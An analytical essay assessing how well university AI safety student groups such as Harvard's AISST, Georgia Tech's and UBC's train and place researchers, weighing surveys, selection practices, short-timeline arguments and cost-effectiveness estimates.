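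Even from these works, one cannot tell how much the group taught their authors. Members spent the summer in San Francisco, London, Washington and elsewhere, often with collaborators from other institutions. The blog post says that "many come to AISST equipped to contribute" and that others learned through the fellowships, Saturday training and member meetings, but it does not say which authors were already equipped. The list is good evidence that AISST had gathered capable researchers, including some undergraduates. Crediting its training would require knowing how many of the 11 student works had authors who could not do that kind of research when they joined.

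### Wu's own route into research

Wu is on the list for the survey of Harvard undergraduates. His main technical work, the paper on rare outputs that he wrote with Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, came out a little later, in October 2024. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it for 2025. Wu finished his undergraduate thesis the same year and went on to OpenAI.

Wu's path closely follows the 2022 organizer's ranking, since he did research with an experienced collaborator while still a student, but he found that collaborator at an outside nonprofit. Bashkansky found hers on campus, working with Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer science professor, and the graduate student Kenneth Li on a project showing that chatbots gradually stop following their instructions. AISST may have helped both of them in ways that a paper wouldn't show. It gave them friends who cared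 about the same problems, and Wu remembered one of those friends telling him to take safety work seriously. He was also a strong mathematics student who directed the group, so his career is weak evidence of what an ordinary member could expect from it.

In 2022, the organizers expected to run short of people who could supervise those entering the field. Wu has since begun doing this as a mentor at MATS.

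## Judging whether university groups work

Most universities have less money and fewer experts to draw on than Harvard, so their groups are a better guide to what an ordinary group can achieve.

### Broad courses and a few exceptional students

In 2022, an organizer in Georgia Tech's effective altruism group argued that a student group could reach dozens of people with fairly little effort. The group had just taken 33 people through AGISF. About 30 of them were new to the group, and around 15 of the 33 now planned to work in AI safety. That is a very high rate, but the plans were at most a few months old. The organizer recommended emailing computer science students in bulk, giving away books, and sending people to an online course if nobody on campus could teach one. The organizer also thought the advertising should probably avoid the terms "artificial general intelligence" and "existential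 risk" to look more mainstream.

By 2024, organizers had turned against parts of this advice. People from 13 groups gave their opinions on 27 strategy questions in a virtual meeting, seven written retrospectives and a workshop vote by around 15 organizers. Nine voters wanted advertising to mention catastrophic risk explicitly, and one was half against. They voted nine to two for accepting fewer than half of the applicants to introductory courses. They also voted nine to two for silent reading in meetings, although perhaps most groups still assigned the reading as homework.

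The resulting guide labels some of these views "very confident", but that only means the organizers agreed. Nobody had compared groups that did the reading in meetings with groups that didn't. The voters also went to the same workshop and mostly taught from the same curriculum, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine separate successes would be.

Yixiong and Parv, organizers of the dedicated AI safety group that had since formed at Georgia Tech, published figures in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. They report over 160 applications to the introductory fellowship in 2024–25 and 16 cohorts of six to eight students. They estimate that over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members were past fellows, but that fewer than 20% of fellows became engaged, which is about 25 people at most. The 90% figure doesn't show that the fellowship changed anyone's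 mind, because the fellowship was the main way into the group and nearly every member would have taken it anyway.

A year later, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative announced that more than 15 members had gone into paid fellowships and full-time roles. The organizers mainly advised finding a few exceptional people and spending a lot of time with them, especially one to one. Parv himself became an organizer within about a week of a dinner with Yixiong, and is now chief of staff at METR.

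However, the organizers noticed that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or was likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. They also chose whom to focus on partly by looking for impressive achievements. People with such achievements tend to do well anyway, so their success is poor evidence that the one-to-one meetings helped.

The group still accepted most applicants to its introductory program in spring 2026, taking 89 of 115, or 77%. The previous fall, it had turned away several people it later thought were great. The organizers concluded that selection is noisy and recommended running more introductory cohorts. Light support for mid-level participants failed. About 40 people joined cohorts that worked through the ARENA curriculum with help on request, and only two still work with the group. Some of the others may have gone on to safety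 work elsewhere, but the organizers dropped the program. A year earlier, most of the program's first eight participants had planned full-time careers in safety research.

The University of British Columbia's group also drew more interest than its founders, Lucy and Josh, had hoped for. According to their *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they had hoped to get one to three students excited, and about 50 took part in the first year's programs. Josh had believed that many students gave their careers so little thought that strong arguments about AI risk would be enough to redirect them. Participants in the technical course rated the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale in the first and last sessions. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, and the median stayed at 3.5.

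As with Harvard's ratings, even that small rise could come entirely from people leaving. If the six missing respondents had started at an average of about 2.7, the rise could have occurred without the remaining 16 changing their minds.

Josh suggested several reasons for the weak result. Safety jobs are scarce and competitive, Vancouver has no significant safety organization, and people often need months or years to absorb the arguments. The founders had also defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias and deepfakes, and then found that members worried about extinction were consistently outnumbered.

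Yet about seven former participants now work in AI safety, and the founders guess that the group influenced at least some of them. An average can easily hide this influence. If three out of 22 people change careers completely and nobody else changes, the average hardly moves, even though the group has done what it set out to do. This is a good reason to follow individuals for a few years rather than rely on an end-of-term survey.

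### Finding someone to take over

A group that selects for research talent may find that nobody wants to run it. A former head of Oxford's AI safety group describes this problem in an account of mistakes from a year in charge. The group had set out to gather technical students who liked research, and those students thought research was more interesting and prestigious than organizing. The former head was already busy and did not feel suited to the role, but took it because nobody else seemed willing. The next handover went well, which the former head puts down to luck.

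The Oxford organizer also regretted trying to please everyone. The group wanted philosophers, economists, social scientists and engineers at once, and ended up doing a mediocre job for each. It kept putting on talks, which took a lot of work, although the keenest members were happy with just socials.

Harvard's group had to replace its leaders too. Wu became director after others had graduated, according to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the main funder of such groups. Harvard was lucky to have a successor who was both a strong researcher and willing to do the job. Even people who train as organizers often leave for research. The Pathfinder Fellowship teaches students to build AI safety groups, but most of its participants so far have gone on to research roles, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026) by the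 career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit also warns that student groups can "easily fall apart without strong organisers".

### Undergraduates and short timelines

*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups*, a post from early 2025, argues that groups have little reason to train students who need five years to become useful if AI can soon do safety research better than people can. The author, Josh, appears to be the co-founder of British Columbia's group. He cites the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who then gave even odds of transformative AI by the end of 2027. Josh argues that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of fully remote jobs. He therefore advises groups to favor graduate students and skilled researchers who could make a meaningful difference within two to three years. He recommends governance for technical students who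 would take longer.

This would leave undergraduates with fewer places and less attention. Yixiong and Parv planned to market to them less and spend less time training them, although the same post recommends targeting freshmen because they are still open-minded and can help run the group for several years. In fall 2025, Georgia Tech's technical fellowship accepted 18 of 67 undergraduates (27%) and half of the 54 graduate students. Graduate students' greater experience probably explains some of that gap. In the spring, when places were less scarce, the two acceptance rates were almost equal.

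A commenter on Josh's post thought he had exaggerated the advantage of graduate students. The commenter wrote that people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often be the better choice even over two years. Another commenter regretted much of the time spent starting an AI safety club in college, because it took time away from gaining skills and experience in direct work. Josh had partly anticipated this second point. He told organizers who do useful research not to give it up for the group, since organizers often went on to have the most impactful careers of anyone in these groups.

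An organizer at the University of Chicago, replying to Yixiong and Parv, defended giving beginners a first research project. The project might save a student a year, the organizer said, but the path to a good safety organization would still take three years or more. The organizer argued that student groups can achieve much more if AI takes longer to arrive, so they should plan for that case even if they think it less likely. The organizer doubts short timelines and admitted to being biased for that reason.

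In 2026, Bergal replied to a similar worry by saying that some university students had started doing useful work within a year of first getting involved. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) says that the most talented students quite often land a full-time job within six to 12 months of first becoming vaguely interested. Neither source describes this pace as usual. Wu took longer, entering Harvard in 2021 and publishing his main technical paper three years later. Under Josh's rule, he would have been a borderline case as a freshman, but he went on to run the group.

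The Chicago organizer's argument seems right for most student groups. These groups have far better access to undergraduates than to professors, and the 13-group guide reports that most organizers found graduate students hard to attract. But the argument weakens with each year of rapid AI progress. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suspected that about half of the people who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that most of the field's impact came from helping people understand the situation, which does not require being better at research than AI.

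### Supplying staff to AI companies

When Davies announced the Harvard group in 2022, he conceded that some students it introduced to AI might later help deploy harmful systems. He thought speeding up the arrival of AGI carried serious risks, and said the group was working to reduce them.

Some critics think the wider movement has already done this on a large scale. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that people concerned with alignment played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so brought advanced AI closer. *What just happened?* claims that "alignment research" at those three companies was twisted toward making AI more capable. A commenter on Bergal's post concluded that if the companies count as products of field-building, it has probably been "strongly net negative to date".

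Bergal answered that anyone who blames the movement for the companies should also credit it for the wider effort to prevent catastrophe. She thinks the world would otherwise have faced the same dangers slightly later and less prepared. She also expects new recruits to speed up AI much less than the early ones did, because so much money and talent now goes into it anyway.

Another reply is that a training program can improve the ratio of capabilities to safety workers even if it adds equally to both groups. Suppose 10,000 people are making AI more capable and 1,000 are making it safer, and the program adds 500 to each group. The first group grows by 5% and the second by 50%, so the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1. These numbers are made up, and the real ones look better, since a commenter from MATS said that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities.

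The ratio doesn't resolve the critics' objection, though, because it includes every safety researcher at an AI company as a gain. The critics argue that this work can help a company build and sell stronger systems. Bergal presents Wu, now at OpenAI, as a success, but someone who thinks safety jobs at such companies do harm would count him as a loss. Any judgment of a group like Harvard's therefore depends heavily on one's view of the companies its graduates join. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who believe most current safety work is harmful could still support the parts they think are good. A student group could do something similar by inviting these critics to speak before its members apply for jobs.

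### What people say influenced them

In July 2026, Chin and Rodskog urged students to found more groups, noting that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one. They cited a 2023 survey in which university groups were the most common influence on the careers of people working on catastrophic risks.

Bergal's team ran that survey. They asked people who worked on such risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them a list to choose from. Of the 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group. Sixty-six named 80,000 Hours, 38 named effective altruism conferences and 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of work on AI risk.

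University groups came first partly because the team counted all of them together but listed authors separately. Yudkowsky, William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Scott Alexander together have 101 mentions. That total may count some respondents twice, but "reading" could well have ranked above "university group" if the team had counted it as one item.

The survey also mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when few AI safety groups existed; Harvard's started in 2022. Many of the 82 people must have meant effective altruism groups, so the result is only indirect evidence about groups like AISST. Bergal warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organizations, and that people may have had the funder's projects in mind when the funder was asking. A similar survey of about 200 people in 2020 was invitation-only, and Open Philanthropy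 mostly invited people it or its advisors knew.

Neither survey covered people who had joined a group and lost interest, or compared universities with and without one.

Bergal also asked several people, including Wu, how they came to their work, though she says she partly cherry-picked them. According to her account, a lightly edited summary by the AI model Claude, Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. He joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and later went to a long workshop in California. The next winter he did REMIX, an interpretability bootcamp.

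Wu told Bergal that students in HAIST had made sure he applied for things and that "it really felt like they believed in me". He called this "pretty counterfactual" because it made him much more likely to do REMIX and what followed. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, said much the same about the group. He also thought he probably owed his job to a conversation with Redwood's chief executive in a hot tub at a HAIST retreat.

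These accounts are believable, and they are more useful than the survey because they describe how the group helped. Someone nudged Wu to apply, and Kaufman met a future employer. But Wu was going to weekly dinners about existential risk before HAIST existed. He knows his friends' encouragement mattered, but he can only guess what he would have done without it.

### Jobs the group did not cause

Counting jobs has the same weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 students join a group, and 15 later get jobs in AI safety and sincerely call the group a major influence. If 12 of them would have found such jobs anyway, through an online course or a friend, the group has added three people to the field. If two of those three beat equally good applicants to their jobs, it has added one. The group can truthfully advertise 15 placements in either case. It may also have helped the other 12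 start a year earlier, which would give the field 12 more years of work that a count of people leaves out.

Several programs can also count the same person as a success. HAIST, REMIX and the Alignment Research Center could each list Wu as an alumnus or collaborator who went on to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours tries to deal with this by giving partial credit. For example, BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, has nearly 1,000 former students in full-time safety jobs. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of them 10% more likely to enter the field, BlueDot should get credit for nearly 100 careers. The method is sensible, but the 10% is only an illustration, and at 1% the credit would fall to about ten careers.

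The most detailed attempt to put a number on a group like Harvard's is *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), an analysis for the Center for AI Safety. Its unit is the "quality-adjusted research year": one year of work by an average machine-learning scientist, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). For each participant, the analysts calculate

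role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

over 60 years. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. The analysts do the sum once with the program and once without it, and the difference is the benefit.

Their simplest example has ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and 58 years of work ahead. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 in total, if none would otherwise have done any safety-relevant work. If half would have done the same research anyway, the benefit would be 5.8 research years.

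The analysts estimate that a hypothetical group resembling HAIST and MAIA, with a budget of $350,000, produces 50 research years, or about 140 per million dollars. Their estimate is 170 per million dollars for paying a talented scientist directly for a year, and 340 per million for stipends for undergraduate researchers. The group's total was 980 research years before the analysts allowed for productivity, people leaving AI, and a discount of 20% for each year's delay. At that discount rate, research done eight years from now is worth about a sixth as much as research done today.

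The analysts call their inputs "first-pass guesses" and say that the result could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which research matters. They also leave out policy work, which is now half of AISST's introductory program. A funder can therefore learn very little from the figure of 140 about whether to pay for a group. The model is more useful for seeing what the answer depends on. For instance, the student group ranks first among the four student programs at very high discount rates, because some of its members are already PhD students, and joint last at very low ones. That somewhat supports Josh's case for graduate students, if one shares his timelines.

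A group could get better evidence by tracking the applicants it turns away. Georgia Tech's group rejected 164 applications in fall 2025, and its organizers admit the selection was noisy, so applicants who just missed a place were probably much like those who just got one. In two or three years, the organizers could check how many from each set work in AI safety. The comparison would be better still if they chose among borderline applicants by lottery next time. With a few dozen people in each set, it could detect only a large effect, but several universities could pool their results.
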